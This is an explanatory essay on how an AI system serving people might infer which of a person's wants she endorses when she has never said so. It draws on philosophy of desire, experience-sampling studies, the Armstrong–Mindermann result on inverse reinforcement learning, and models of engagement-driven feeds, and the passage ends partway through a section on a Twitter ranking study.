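# Inferring a person's endorsements when they have never stated them

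## Second-order desires and why most wants have none attached

A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Someone who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire. If she also wishes she did not want cigarettes, that wish is a second-order desire. Philosophers introduced the distinction to explain how a person can do what she wants and still feel that the want moved her against her will. It also matters for AI systems meant to serve people, because they have to settle which wants to serve. One proposal is that an AI should satisfy the wants people endorse, meaning those they approve of having, and leave aside the ones they disown. But people have never voiced an attitude toward most of their wants, and they may never have formed one.

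### Frankfurt's addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew the distinction in a 1971 paper, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". He thought persons differ from other creatures in their ability to want different desires from the ones they have, rather than in their intelligence. Many animals want things, and some appear to deliberate, but he thought only humans have this ability.

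Course notes on the paper from Pomona College collect Frankfurt's definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is whichever first-order desire actually moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them. The doctor wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it, so he does not want the craving to become his will. He therefore has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

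Frankfurt considered second-order volitions essential to being a person. He used the term "wanton" for a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions, and he counted all nonhuman animals, young children and some adults as wantons. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his wants moves him to act.

Frankfurt illustrates this with two addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug, wants to be rid of the craving, and takes the drug anyway. He can sensibly say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict has the same craving and also takes the drug, but he has never considered whether he wants to have the craving. He may have other desires that conflict with it and still have no preference about which prevails. Frankfurt later adds a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition. An observer who saw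 only the drug-taking could not tell the three apart.

Most adults are not wantons, but a person can be in the wanton's position about a single want. Suppose Ana scrolls on her phone until one o'clock every night and has never said, or asked herself, whether she wants to want this. She may have firm views about some of her other desires, such as her ambition. But she might have no attitude about the scrolling, like the wanton addict, or she might have one she hasn't noticed yet, which could be an unstated endorsement.

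### Three ways of serving a person

The question of which wants to serve came up in an argument about whether AI would kill everyone. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that wanting even very alien minds to get what they want is a human value. He wrote that an AI will not share this value unless someone works out how to instill it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that humans care a little about the preferences of creatures too weak to bargain with them, and would collectively give far more than a millionth of their resources to protecting those preferences. He saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would spare less than a trillionth.

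Soares granted that a trillionth might be enough for people to have an enjoyable future if the AI spent it in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would. An AI could go by what people do, what they say, or what they would say after a good deal of thought, which most of them have not done. If it simply granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would come out alive and well. He also asked what an AI trying to satisfy preferences would do with a baby, and whether it would let the baby age.

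Christiano thought this made the target look narrower than it is. He argued that people who try to help a creature and find that it strongly dislikes the help will try something else. Respecting someone's preferences ordinarily includes respecting her autonomy, and he did not think an AI had to go "all the way to extrapolated volition" to avoid killing everyone. Soares replied that he was less worried about help that people would immediately hate than about creatures with inconsistent preferences who approve of each step and end up in a situation they would have rejected at the start. He remarked that many teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if given the power.

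Christiano may well be right that ordinary decency is enough to keep people alive. But that is a minimal standard, and an AI that met it would still have to decide what to do about Ana at half past midnight.

The simplest policy is to serve present wants. Ana wants the next video, so the AI finds her a good one. Her wants are easy to see, but this policy can fail even when the person isn't conflicted. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request without helping him.

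Yudkowsky's own answer was extrapolated volition, meaning what a person would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wishes she were. He proposed it as a goal for a very powerful AI acting for humankind as a whole, on matters where people's extrapolated wishes agree, but the idea also applies to one person. He grades extrapolations by "distance", roughly how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Fred would accept the correction about the boxes at once, so the distance is short. At medium distance, the result would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible. In another example, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. He says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky interprets Fred's volition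 as not including the killing, and rates that as a medium-distance judgment.

Yudkowsky also warned that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. He noted that society makes exceptions, such as for parents with children, and thought an AI would call for different precautions.

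The conditions built into the extrapolation can also decide its result. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, lists several: that people knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. An AI that imagines Ana with better self-control will very likely imagine her asleep by eleven. This assumes that her scrolling is a failure of self-control, but the extrapolation was meant to find out whether it is, or whether she just likes to end the day that way.

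The endorsed-desire standard lies between these two policies. Under this standard, serving a person means satisfying the wants she endorses. An AI following it would help the unwilling addict quit, but would not treat the willing addict's craving as foreign to her. A commenter on Soares's post came close to this standard, writing that anyone who really cares about an alien's preferences can also care about how the alien reflects on them, since that is only a preference about preferences.

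The standard is appealing because it relies on an attitude the person already has. Whether the unwilling addict disowns his craving is a fact about him today, and he can correct anyone who gets it wrong. Nobody can ask a better-informed, calmer version of him. That version isn't neutral either, because the usual improvements (full information, rational reflection, no pressure, plenty of time) are themselves preferences about how to form preferences, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. Not everyone shares them, and some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives. So an AI would need to know some of a person's higher-order attitudes before it could decide how to idealize her. Yudkowsky's definition already draws on such attitudes through its clause about the people we wish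 we were, and he says that "we may want things we don't want to want".

The standard has unresolved problems even when a person has a second-order desire. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak higher-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. That seems right, since a man's faint wish that he cared less for sugar is not a request to remove it from his kitchen. The Pomona College notes raise the question of why one should stop at the second order, when a person could also have desires about her second-order desires. Frankfurt's later account of being satisfied with a desire was partly meant to address this worry. The more basic problem is that the standard can't be applied to people like Ana, who have no second-order desire about the want in question.

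### How often wants conflict with anything

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) gives the best evidence of how common Ana's position is, though that evidence is indirect. The study collected usable data from 205 people in and around the German city of Würzburg. They were aged 18 to 55, with an average age of 25, and almost three quarters were university students. For a week, each carried a BlackBerry that signaled seven times a day, at random moments within a 14-hour window. At each signal, they reported whether they were feeling a desire or had felt one in the past half hour. If so, they said what it was for, how strong it was, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They also rated how much it conflicted with their personal goals, from 0 (no conflict) to 4 (very high conflict).

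Participants answered 92% of the signals and reported 7,827 desires. The most common desire was to eat, at 28%, followed by sleep and drink, and media use made up 8%. Participants rated 53.2% of the desires as not conflicting with any goal, 14.7% as conflicting mildly, 12.4% somewhat, and about a fifth quite a lot or highly. The correlation between a desire's strength and how much it conflicted was practically zero.

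For a little over 4,100 of those 7,827 desires, people who had just stopped to consider the question could name no goal that the desire conflicted with. Such conflict is the most likely thing to make a person ask whether she wants to have a desire. Someone who is thirsty and drinks a glass of water has no reason to ask. Most everyday desires therefore probably come and go without any second-order attitude, or at least without one that the person is aware of. This is still an inference, because the researchers asked about goals and never asked whether people wanted to have their desires. The sample was also young, student-heavy and drawn from one city.

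That wording also explains why we cannot treat the 53.2% as endorsed. A goal is something a person wants to achieve, so when a desire for pie conflicts with a diet, two first-order desires conflict. A smoker who worries about her lungs but has never thought about her desire for cigarettes would report high conflict on the five-point scale without objecting to the desire itself. Frankfurt's wanton addict can also be torn between desires without taking a side. The other 47% of desires therefore need not have higher-order attitudes attached either. The absence of conflict is even weaker evidence of such attitudes, because a person could give a zero both to a want she is glad to have and to one she has never thought about.

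Some people are also more likely than others to report no conflict, for reasons that have little to do with approving of their desires. Hofmann and colleagues found that people with a strong sense of entitlement reported less conflict than others. Yet when 69 outside raters judged how problematic each type of desire is for the average person, they rated the entitled participants' desires as, if anything, slightly more problematic. Such people may not notice conflicts that others would. People high in self-control also reported less conflict, but the raters judged their desires to be less problematic, which suggests that they had arranged their days to meet fewer temptations. Wenzel et al. (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, reanalyzed four datasets in which 559 people reported on their daily lives in real time, and also linked high self-control to fewer conflicts between desires and goals. An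 AI that took the absence of reported conflict as endorsement would treat entitlement, good habits and inattention alike as approval.

A companion paper offers a little more evidence about Ana because it broke the same data down by type of desire. In *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) found that desires for media use conflicted with other goals more than the average desire did, although people tried to resist them less often than average. When people did resist, they gave in 42% of the time, the highest failure rate for any kind of desire in the study. Many people who reach for a screen therefore also want something that conflicts with it, which makes it somewhat more likely that Ana does too. But this doesn't show what she thinks of her desire to use her phone, and she might have reported no conflict if the researchers had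 surveyed her at half past midnight.

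## What an endorsement could be if it was never voiced

Suppose Ana endorses her late-night scrolling but has never told anyone. Her endorsement might be a thought she has kept to herself, an opinion she formed years ago and rarely thinks about, or the lack of any wish to be different. Philosophers have proposed at least six accounts of what such an endorsement could be, mostly while working on other problems such as free will and the nature of value. Ana already has an endorsement under some accounts but not others, and an AI would need different evidence for each.

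### Attitudes she already has

The simplest possibility is that Ana has a conscious attitude that she keeps private. For example, she may have put the phone down one night and thought how glad she was to have this to look forward to. If she still thinks so, her approval is a fact about her now. The best evidence would be what she says when she has no reason to hide anything, or what she has written only for herself.

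Yaron Senderowicz (2024), in *The first-person perspective and second-order desires*, holds that second-order desires are always conscious, and that anyone who has one knows by reflection that she has it. If so, Ana cannot have a second-order desire without knowing it, and once she has answered candidly there is nothing further to find. But he mostly assumes this. For support he cites the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who argued that rational creatures cannot be "self-blind", meaning able to learn about their own minds only as an outsider would. In the passage he quotes, Shoemaker claims only that a person will be aware of such a state or will become aware of it under certain conditions, such as reflecting on the matter. Ana has never reflected on the matter, so Shoemaker's claim allows for her having an attitude she hasn't noticed.

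Senderowicz's main argument is that someone who rationally wants to have a desire, for its own sake, must already have that desire. Suppose Jill wants to want to refrain from smoking, and wants this for its own sake. She knows that a desire to refrain moves a person toward refraining. Senderowicz argues that she therefore can't rationally want that desire and be indifferent to whether she smokes. She would be like someone who knows that water contains hydrogen, wants a glass of water, and doesn't want to drink anything with hydrogen in it. So Jill must already have a first-order desire not to smoke. It is a "deliberative" desire, one she reached by reflection, and she may have it without feeling any spontaneous urge to refrain. Senderowicz concludes that the difference between this desire and the second-order one is merely verbal.

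He considers a possible counterexample, a woman who loves her husband, no longer feels attracted to him, and wishes she did. He supposes that she would be motivated to take a harmless drug that restored the attraction, and infers that she has a deliberative desire for physical intimacy after all. That doesn't seem to follow, because she may want intimacy only if it comes with attraction. The argument also doesn't cover cases where someone wants to have a desire only as a means to something else, like Frankfurt's doctor, who hoped to feel a craving in order to understand his patients.

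If the argument works, it helps somewhat with Ana. If she wished, for its own sake, that she wanted to sleep instead of scrolling, she would also have a considered desire to sleep, which might be easier to detect in her plans than an attitude toward her desires. But Senderowicz says that deliberative desires come from deliberation. If Ana has never deliberated about her evenings, on his account she neither endorses the scrolling nor disowns it.

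Other philosophers allow that a person can have an attitude while she isn't thinking of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* entry observes that only a few of the vast number of things an adult believes can be at the front of her mind at any moment. In a 1994 paper, Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A person already holds a dispositional belief, and considering the subject brings it to mind. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that she doesn't yet hold. While Ana is thinking about lunch, she still believes that her sister lives in Leeds, and she would remember this if someone asked. She has probably never believed that her sister's street has fewer than nine thousand lampposts. She would agree at once if asked, but she would be working out the answer rather than remembering it.

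Audi's distinction is about belief, but it also applies to endorsement if people can retain attitudes toward their wants. Perhaps Ana gave up reading in bed two summers ago, noticed that she preferred her phone, and was pleased to have found something she enjoyed so much. If that approval has lasted, she has a standing endorsement, even when she is asleep. If she has instead never considered the matter but would approve if asked, she has only a readiness to endorse. That readiness is also a fact about her now, but she hasn't yet approved of her preference.

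Neither her answer to a question nor the speed of the answer can distinguish the two, as the lampposts show. Signs from before the question are better evidence, such as an old message to a friend or her irritation when someone mocked the habit. A standing attitude should also produce several kinds of reaction. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* borrows an example from Gilbert Ryle, who noted that a person who believes the ice is dangerously thin will tell herself so without hesitation, tell others, and agree with people who say the same.

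Schwitzgebel's own view makes Audi's distinction harder to apply. He thinks having a belief is being disposed to act and react in many such ways. If endorsements work like that too, Ana endorses her want if she has enough of the right dispositions, whether or not she ever formed an opinion that she now remembers. But she might have only half of them. If she defends the scrolling to her friends but feels a little sick about it when she is alone, it could be wrong to say either that she endorses it or that she doesn't.

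### Satisfaction and policy

Frankfurt's later account requires less of a person. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), he argued that someone who endorses a desire need not also endorse her endorsement, and so on without end, because she only has to be satisfied with it. He defined satisfaction as a state of the whole mind that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition" (quoted in Peeters 2016, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). Satisfaction requires no belief, feeling or intention, so there is nothing further to endorse. Frankfurt meant it as an addition to a higher-order desire. Ana may have no such desire, so to apply his account to her we would have to drop that requirement and ask only whether anything in her inclines her to change the want. The answer is a fact about her now, and the evidence that nothing does would be that she doesn't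 complain about the scrolling or try to cut down.

This condition is too easy to satisfy. Peeters objects that someone who is resigned, depressed or bored, or who has never considered changing, also has no inclination to change. Frankfurt anticipated the last case and required the absence to be reflective, meaning that it comes from the person's understanding and evaluation of how things are with her. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, replies that he can't see how anyone evaluates her own condition without taking a stance on it, which Frankfurt had said she need not do. Ana fails the requirement because she has never reflected on her scrolling, but without it almost every want that nobody is trying to change counts as endorsed.

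Michael Bratman's account is more definite. He thinks people have self-governing policies, which are general intentions about how much weight to give their own desires when deciding what to do. Ana might have a policy of counting her wish to watch videos as a good reason to stay up, while someone else might give the same wish no weight after midnight. A resolution to be in bed by eleven would not be such a policy, because it concerns an action rather than the weight of a desire.

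Frankfurt had trouble explaining why a second-order desire should count as a person's own stance when it is just another of her desires. Bratman answers that plans and policies organize a person's life over time. What she decided last month still guides her today, so she doesn't have to decide again every day, and other people can rely on her. A passing wish to be different doesn't do this. Bratman also kept a version of Frankfurt's satisfaction condition, under which a policy counts as her own stance only if it doesn't conflict with her other policies of the same kind.

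Ana could have such a policy without ever announcing it, and perhaps without adopting it at any particular moment. Suppose she turns down breakfast meetings, has moved her exercise class to lunchtime, and doesn't reconsider each night whether to stay up. Together, these are what we would expect if she had decided that her late evenings were worth protecting. She would already have the policy, though an observer might need weeks to see it. It is hard to tell a policy from a habit, which could keep her up just as late without her giving the desire any weight in her reasoning. An interruption might help distinguish them. If her sister visits for a week, Ana will probably find another time for the videos or decide that the visit matters more if she has a policy, but may hardly notice that they are gone if she has a habit.

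Evidence of this kind would be fairly strong, but it will exist for only a small share of anyone's wants, since few people have a policy about thirst, for example. Bratman also had to answer a challenge, going back to Plato, that a person's policies matter only because they reflect her judgments about what is good. If that is right, an AI should look for those judgments.

### Worth doing and worth wanting

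In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson argued against Frankfurt that people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they would like to be moved by. An attitude toward the desire comes later, if at all, since someone who has judged an action worth doing will normally be content to be moved by the desire to do it. Watson located a person's point of view in these judgments of worth, and noted that some desires have no support from them. One of his examples is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket, but sees no value in doing so.

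If Watson is right, an AI would have much more evidence to use. Ana may never have thought about wanting to scroll, but she has probably had many thoughts about scrolling, such as that she has earned it or that there is nothing to get up for tomorrow. On this account, she endorses the want if she judges that scrolling is a worthwhile way to end the day. If she has made that judgment, it is a fact about her now. The evidence for it would be the reasons she weighs, and perhaps the advice she gives to a friend who does the same thing.

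Ana's behavior is less reliable evidence of her judgments. In the first paper of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Michael Smith argues that someone who judges an option desirable must normally have some desire for it. People deliberate in order to act, and if someone could coherently judge an option desirable and not care, Smith sees no further consideration that would move her. But he accepts the philosopher Michael Stocker's point that tiredness, illness, apathy or despair can leave a person able to see the good in something but without the will to pursue it. Smith considers such a person irrational, though Stocker did not. On either view, Ana could judge at half past midnight that sleep would be better and have no desire for it.

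However, a person's judgment that something is worth doing can differ from her attitude toward wanting to do it. She may think that answering work email at night is worth doing but hate how badly she wants to do it. Watson conceded in 1987 that people sometimes wholeheartedly embrace a course of action that they don't judge best. Ana might call the videos a complete waste of time and still be entirely happy to watch them. Bratman replies to the challenge from Plato by arguing that judgments of value often leave open what to do. If Ana thinks that reading and scrolling are equally good ways to end the day, a policy can settle which she will make time for, even though her judgments don't.

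*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999), reprinted from the same 1989 symposium, defines values as exactly those things we would tend to value under ideal conditions for valuing. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) explains that, for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and the ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance. On this view, a person can't properly tell whether she values something until she has imagined, as vividly and thoroughly as she can, what it would be like to have it.

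Lewis wanted to explain what is valuable, not what Ana endorses, and he wrote of what "we" would value. But Nolan notes that when people's dispositions differ, someone talking about what is valuable may, in the extreme case, be speaking only for himself, so we can adapt Lewis's account to one person. If Ana already desires to desire the scrolling, she has an ordinary second-order desire. But she might have no such desire and still be disposed to form one if she fully imagined the half hour in bed, the mornings that follow, and a year of evenings spent that way. On this account, she then endorses the scrolling tonight even if she has never thought about wanting it.

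This idealization is more modest than the ones in extrapolated volition. It doesn't give Ana better self-control or faster thinking, so it doesn't assume that her scrolling is a lapse. An AI could also try to approximate it by helping her picture the alternatives in detail and then asking what she wants to want. But the exercise might create the attitude it was meant to reveal. After picturing two hundred tired mornings in a row, Ana may come to dislike a want she was at ease with an hour earlier.

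It is also harder to say whether Lewis's account describes Ana now. A glass on a shelf is fragile now, although we explain its fragility by saying what would happen if someone dropped it. Ana could have her disposition now in the same way. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions treats it as an open question whether every disposition has a present basis, as the glass's fragility does in its structure. If Ana's has one, perhaps in her tastes and worries, an AI might learn about it by studying her as she is. If it has none, there may be nothing to study except what she would do. Even then, Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that a statement about what would happen expresses a disposition only in well-behaved cases.

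An older dispute shows how Lewis's and Watson's accounts could give different answers about Ana. According to Pigden's *Desiring to Desire*, Bertrand Russell proposed in 1897 that the good is what we desire to desire, and G. E. Moore objected that we can sensibly wonder whether what we desire to desire is good. Moore was attacking a definition of goodness, but Ana could wonder the same thing about her own desires. She might want to keep her taste for silly videos because she has shared it with her sister since childhood, and still doubt that watching them is worth her time. Her want could then count as endorsed on Lewis's account, but it would not on Watson's.

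Schwitzgebel would say that such differences matter less than philosophers think. In *desiring valuing and believing good* (2012), he describes a man who values having an awesome pickup truck more than going to a four-year college. Approximately the same facts about the man's choices, feelings and regrets make it true both that he values the truck more and that he believes it is better to have. Schwitzgebel allows that these attitudes can partly diverge. His view seems right for someone whose choices and feelings agree, but the endorsed-desire standard matters most for people like the unwilling addict, whose choices and feelings conflict. Treating choices as part of valuing is also risky, because Ana chooses her phone every night, and her scrolling would then count toward her endorsing it.

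The table lists what each account requires and what evidence it admits.

| Account | True of Ana if | Evidence it admits | About her now, or what she would do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private conscious attitude (Senderowicz) | She approves of wanting to scroll, and knows it | Candid answers, private notes | Now |
| Standing attitude (Audi's distinction) | She formed an approval earlier and still has it | Signs that predate any question, the same answer on different occasions, several kinds of reaction | Now; a mere readiness concerns what she would come to think |
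| Satisfaction (Frankfurt) | Nothing in her inclines her to change the want, and on the stricter version this is because she has reflected | No complaints or attempts to cut down, along with signs that she has reflected and isn't resigned | Now |
| Self-governing policy (Bratman) | She has a settled intention to count the want as a reason | Plans that fit together, no nightly reconsidering, how she handles interruptions | Now, though it shows only over time |
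| Judgment of worth (Watson) | She judges scrolling a worthwhile way to end the day | The reasons she weighs, her advice to others | Now, if she has made the judgment |
| Disposition to desire to desire (Lewis) | She would want to want it if she fully imagined it | What she wants to want after picturing the alternatives in detail, perhaps her present tastes and worries | Arguably both |

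## What a person's choices show about the wants behind them

Several of these accounts treat Ana's behavior as evidence, and an AI on her phone could have years of that evidence. The AI could know when she picks the phone up, which videos she finishes and what she does on the night before an early train. Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for wants that an observer infers from choices, and most social media feeds rank their content by what people click on and watch. But even a complete record of what Ana does would fit opposite accounts of what she wants.

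### One set of choices, many possible wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for a simplified setting. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a computer infers a person's goals from her actions. These methods usually assume that people choose well, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the computer has to infer both what a person wants and how she goes wrong in pursuing it.

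The proof uses three objects. A policy, π, lists what a person does in every situation she could be in. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how well it serves what she wants. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all her good sense, and also her biases, forgetfulness and weakness of will. A planner and a reward function together explain her behavior if

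p(R) = π

The observer sees a person's policy π and has to infer both the reward function R and the planner p that turns R into π. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict what the person would do in any situation, so more observation would add nothing. Even then, any reward function can fit, because some planner will always turn it into π.

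Suppose Ana scrolls until 1 a.m. on ordinary nights but goes to sleep at 11 p.m. before an early train. The table gives three absurd explanations that would perfectly fit this behavior or anything else she might do.

| Reward function | Planner | What it would mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for everything else | Picks the action with the highest reward | She wants exactly what she does, down to the minute, and never makes a mistake |
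| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for everything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward | She hates everything she does and unfailingly chooses it |
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and produces her policy anyway | She wants nothing and acts by reflex |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do to avoid contrived ones, doesn't rule out the three absurd pairs. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. In any pair that explains Ana's behavior, applying the planner to the reward function yields her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair needs only a line or two of code beyond the policy, such as "give 1 for whatever the policy picks", so it is about as simple as an explanation can get.

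A sensible explanation is probably longer. For example, it would have to specify how much harder the phone is to resist when Ana is tired, and her policy doesn't determine how much of her behavior comes from tiredness and how much from preference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part without proving it. They point out that people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and that one person's judgment of what is rational can change during a conversation. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would favor the absurd explanations over the sensible ones.

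They did prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function takes almost no extra code, so for every explanation of Ana's behavior, there is another about as simple in which she wants the opposite. The proof assumes a programming language in which such small changes are short to write, as they are in ordinary languages. They also considered measures that penalize slow programs as well as long ones, and the problem remained.

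The theorem is about rewards and doesn't mention second-order desires, but it applies to endorsement because someone has to decide what counts as part of the reward (R) and what counts as a fault in the planner (p). Under the endorsed-desire standard, Ana's urge to use her phone belongs in R if she endorses it and in p if she disowns it. She might want to scroll and be good at arranging her evenings around it, or she might want to sleep and have a weakness for her phone after eleven. Her behavior could be the same either way, but an AI that believed the first would find her better videos, while one that believed the second might dim the screen.

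The theorem still applies if we ask her, because her answers are part of her policy too. When Frankfurt's unwilling addict complains of his craving, we learn something only because we assume that people usually mean what they say. The theorem implies that we can't get an assumption of this kind from behavior alone, though we may still learn a lot from behavior once we have made one.

### Where the assumptions could come from

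Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and observe that people must already share many of them. The theorem applies to human observers as well as computers, yet people constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Most people would say, for instance, that someone is less rational when drunk.

We could look for further evidence inside the person's head. The paper's appendix describes a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against Bob, who has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two motives are opposites here, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the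 code to see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose, but only if we knew what the parts of the program stood for. With a human Alice, we would need to know what the parts of her brain stood for.

Armstrong argues that watching Alice on other occasions, such as when Bob flirts with her, wouldn't settle what she wants, because we would interpret those occasions with the same assumptions. Her behavior would fit equally well with someone who loved only money but acted in every situation like a woman in love. We dismiss that possibility because such a person doesn't resemble any human being we can imagine.

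In later blog posts Armstrong was fairly optimistic. He argued that an AI could adopt the normative assumptions people already make, which show up in regret, surprise and what people say when they have no reason to lie. If Ana is annoyed with herself at one o'clock, she presumably meant to spend the evening differently. Armstrong thought that once the AI had learned how people interpret each other, it could interpret anyone.

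A commenter objected that this only moves the problem. The methods people use to work out each other's wants are also hidden in their heads, and an observer who can't identify the wants from behavior can't identify the methods either. Armstrong agreed that the methods were no easier to find, but thought neither task was hopeless. He suggested looking at the models people use to think about their own situation, and assuming that they prefer what they mark there as better. The commenter replied that someone would still have to decide which of the models in a person's head are her own. For example, if part of Ana thinks she ought to be asleep, that might be her own view, or she might be imagining her mother's.

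The commenter seems to be right that we can't avoid choosing an assumption. But some assumptions are much easier to defend than others, and people can examine them openly. For example, it is reasonable to treat Ana's irritation at one o'clock as a sign of a mistake, and she could object to that assumption.

An earlier blog post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, proposed that an AI treat something as a bias in a person's choices only if she, at some level, regarded it as one. This assumption is very close to the endorsed-desire standard. The post calls such influences "unendorsed factors", such as prejudice and worry. Under this assumption, Ana decides what counts as a bias, but the AI must then find out what she thinks. The post suggests using what she would have endorsed if asked, but concedes that the AI could influence the result by choosing the questions. It also suggests using her behavior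 from the past year, which the AI can no longer change.

### Two selves and one feed

Many models of online behavior assume instead that a person has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and that the thoughtful one knows what she really wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, introduce this assumption with a guest at a party who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might decide that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she is hoping he will put it somewhere else. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, he could safely refill it.

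In their model, "system 1" is impulsive and "system 2" looks ahead. After each video, there is a probability p that system 1 wants another, and then Ana watches the next one before system 2 has a chance to object. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 gets an average value v from each video for as long as it is interested, and after each one it stays interested with probability q. W is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere. The expected number of videos in a session, T, and their expected net value to system 2, S, are then

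E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that system 2 wants. The second covers the rest, when system 2 wants to stop but system 1 keeps her watching. If the expected net value is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app.

The length of a session reveals little about how much of it a person wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each video is worth 2 to Ana while she is interested and nothing afterwards, and that the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere. If q is 0.9 and p is 0, she watches ten videos on average, wants all of them, and gains 10 overall. If q is five sixths and p is 0.8, she also watches ten on average, but she wants only six, watches the other four because she can't stop, and gains only 2. An AI that counted videos would find the same average in both cases.

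Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". If a platform makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. With the second set of numbers, Ana's sessions would reach an average of twelve videos, at which point the app would be worth nothing to her, and she would quit if moreishness rose any further. A platform that took long sessions as a sign of satisfaction would not expect this. But if videos become more enjoyable as well as more moreish, sessions and net value can rise together up to a point, so the model doesn't imply that everything moreish is bad for people.

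The model gives a precise reason not to treat Ana's late nights as approval, but it can't establish that she disapproves. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, a normative assumption that people who trust their more emotional side would reject. A conflict between the two systems is also only a conflict between first-order desires, like the one between pie and a diet. In the model, system 2 also controls the decision to open the app, so Ana's opening it every night would be evidence that she expects to enjoy herself on the whole. That seems wrong for someone who often finds the phone in her hand without having decided anything.

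Ana might be able to train her feed to show her what she really wants. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what this would take. In the model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 decides how long she stays. The feed offers two kinds of content, one more tempting and the other more rewarding for users like her, and its algorithm is designed to maximize the time she spends on it.

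Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ana watches silly clips for 30 minutes whenever she starts and documentaries for 10, though she gets more out of the documentaries. If the feed is built to maximize watch time, it will favor documentaries only if she turns down the clips more than two thirds of the time. Each time she turns one down, she misses the enjoyment she would have got from it. Other users make this harder, because if most people like the clips, the algorithm's initial prediction is that she does too.

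When those other users dominate, refusing is worth the cost only if Ana looks far enough ahead. If documentaries give her a reward of r(b) and clips a smaller reward of r(a), her planning horizon, counted in recommendations, has to be longer than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

With rewards of 10 and 8, she has to look more than five recommendations ahead. With 10 and 9, she has to look more than ten ahead, because she gains less from each improvement. If her horizon is shorter, her best strategy is to watch whatever the feed offers. Shirali also shows that she wouldn't have to look as far ahead if she could press a button, at a small penalty to herself, to signal that she isn't interested. With rewards of 10 and 8 and a penalty of 1, the required horizon falls from 5 to about 4.2.

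The model is idealized, since it assumes that users know their rewards and that the algorithm can predict how each type of user will behave. But the basic point is plausible. Ana's feed may be full of clips because correcting it was never worth the trouble, so an AI shouldn't assume she has approved its contents. Pressing a "not interested" button would be better evidence than an hour of watching, but few people ever press one.

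### What people say about the feeds they get

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed to study how what people engage with relates to what they say they want. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets together, and asked for each tweet whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

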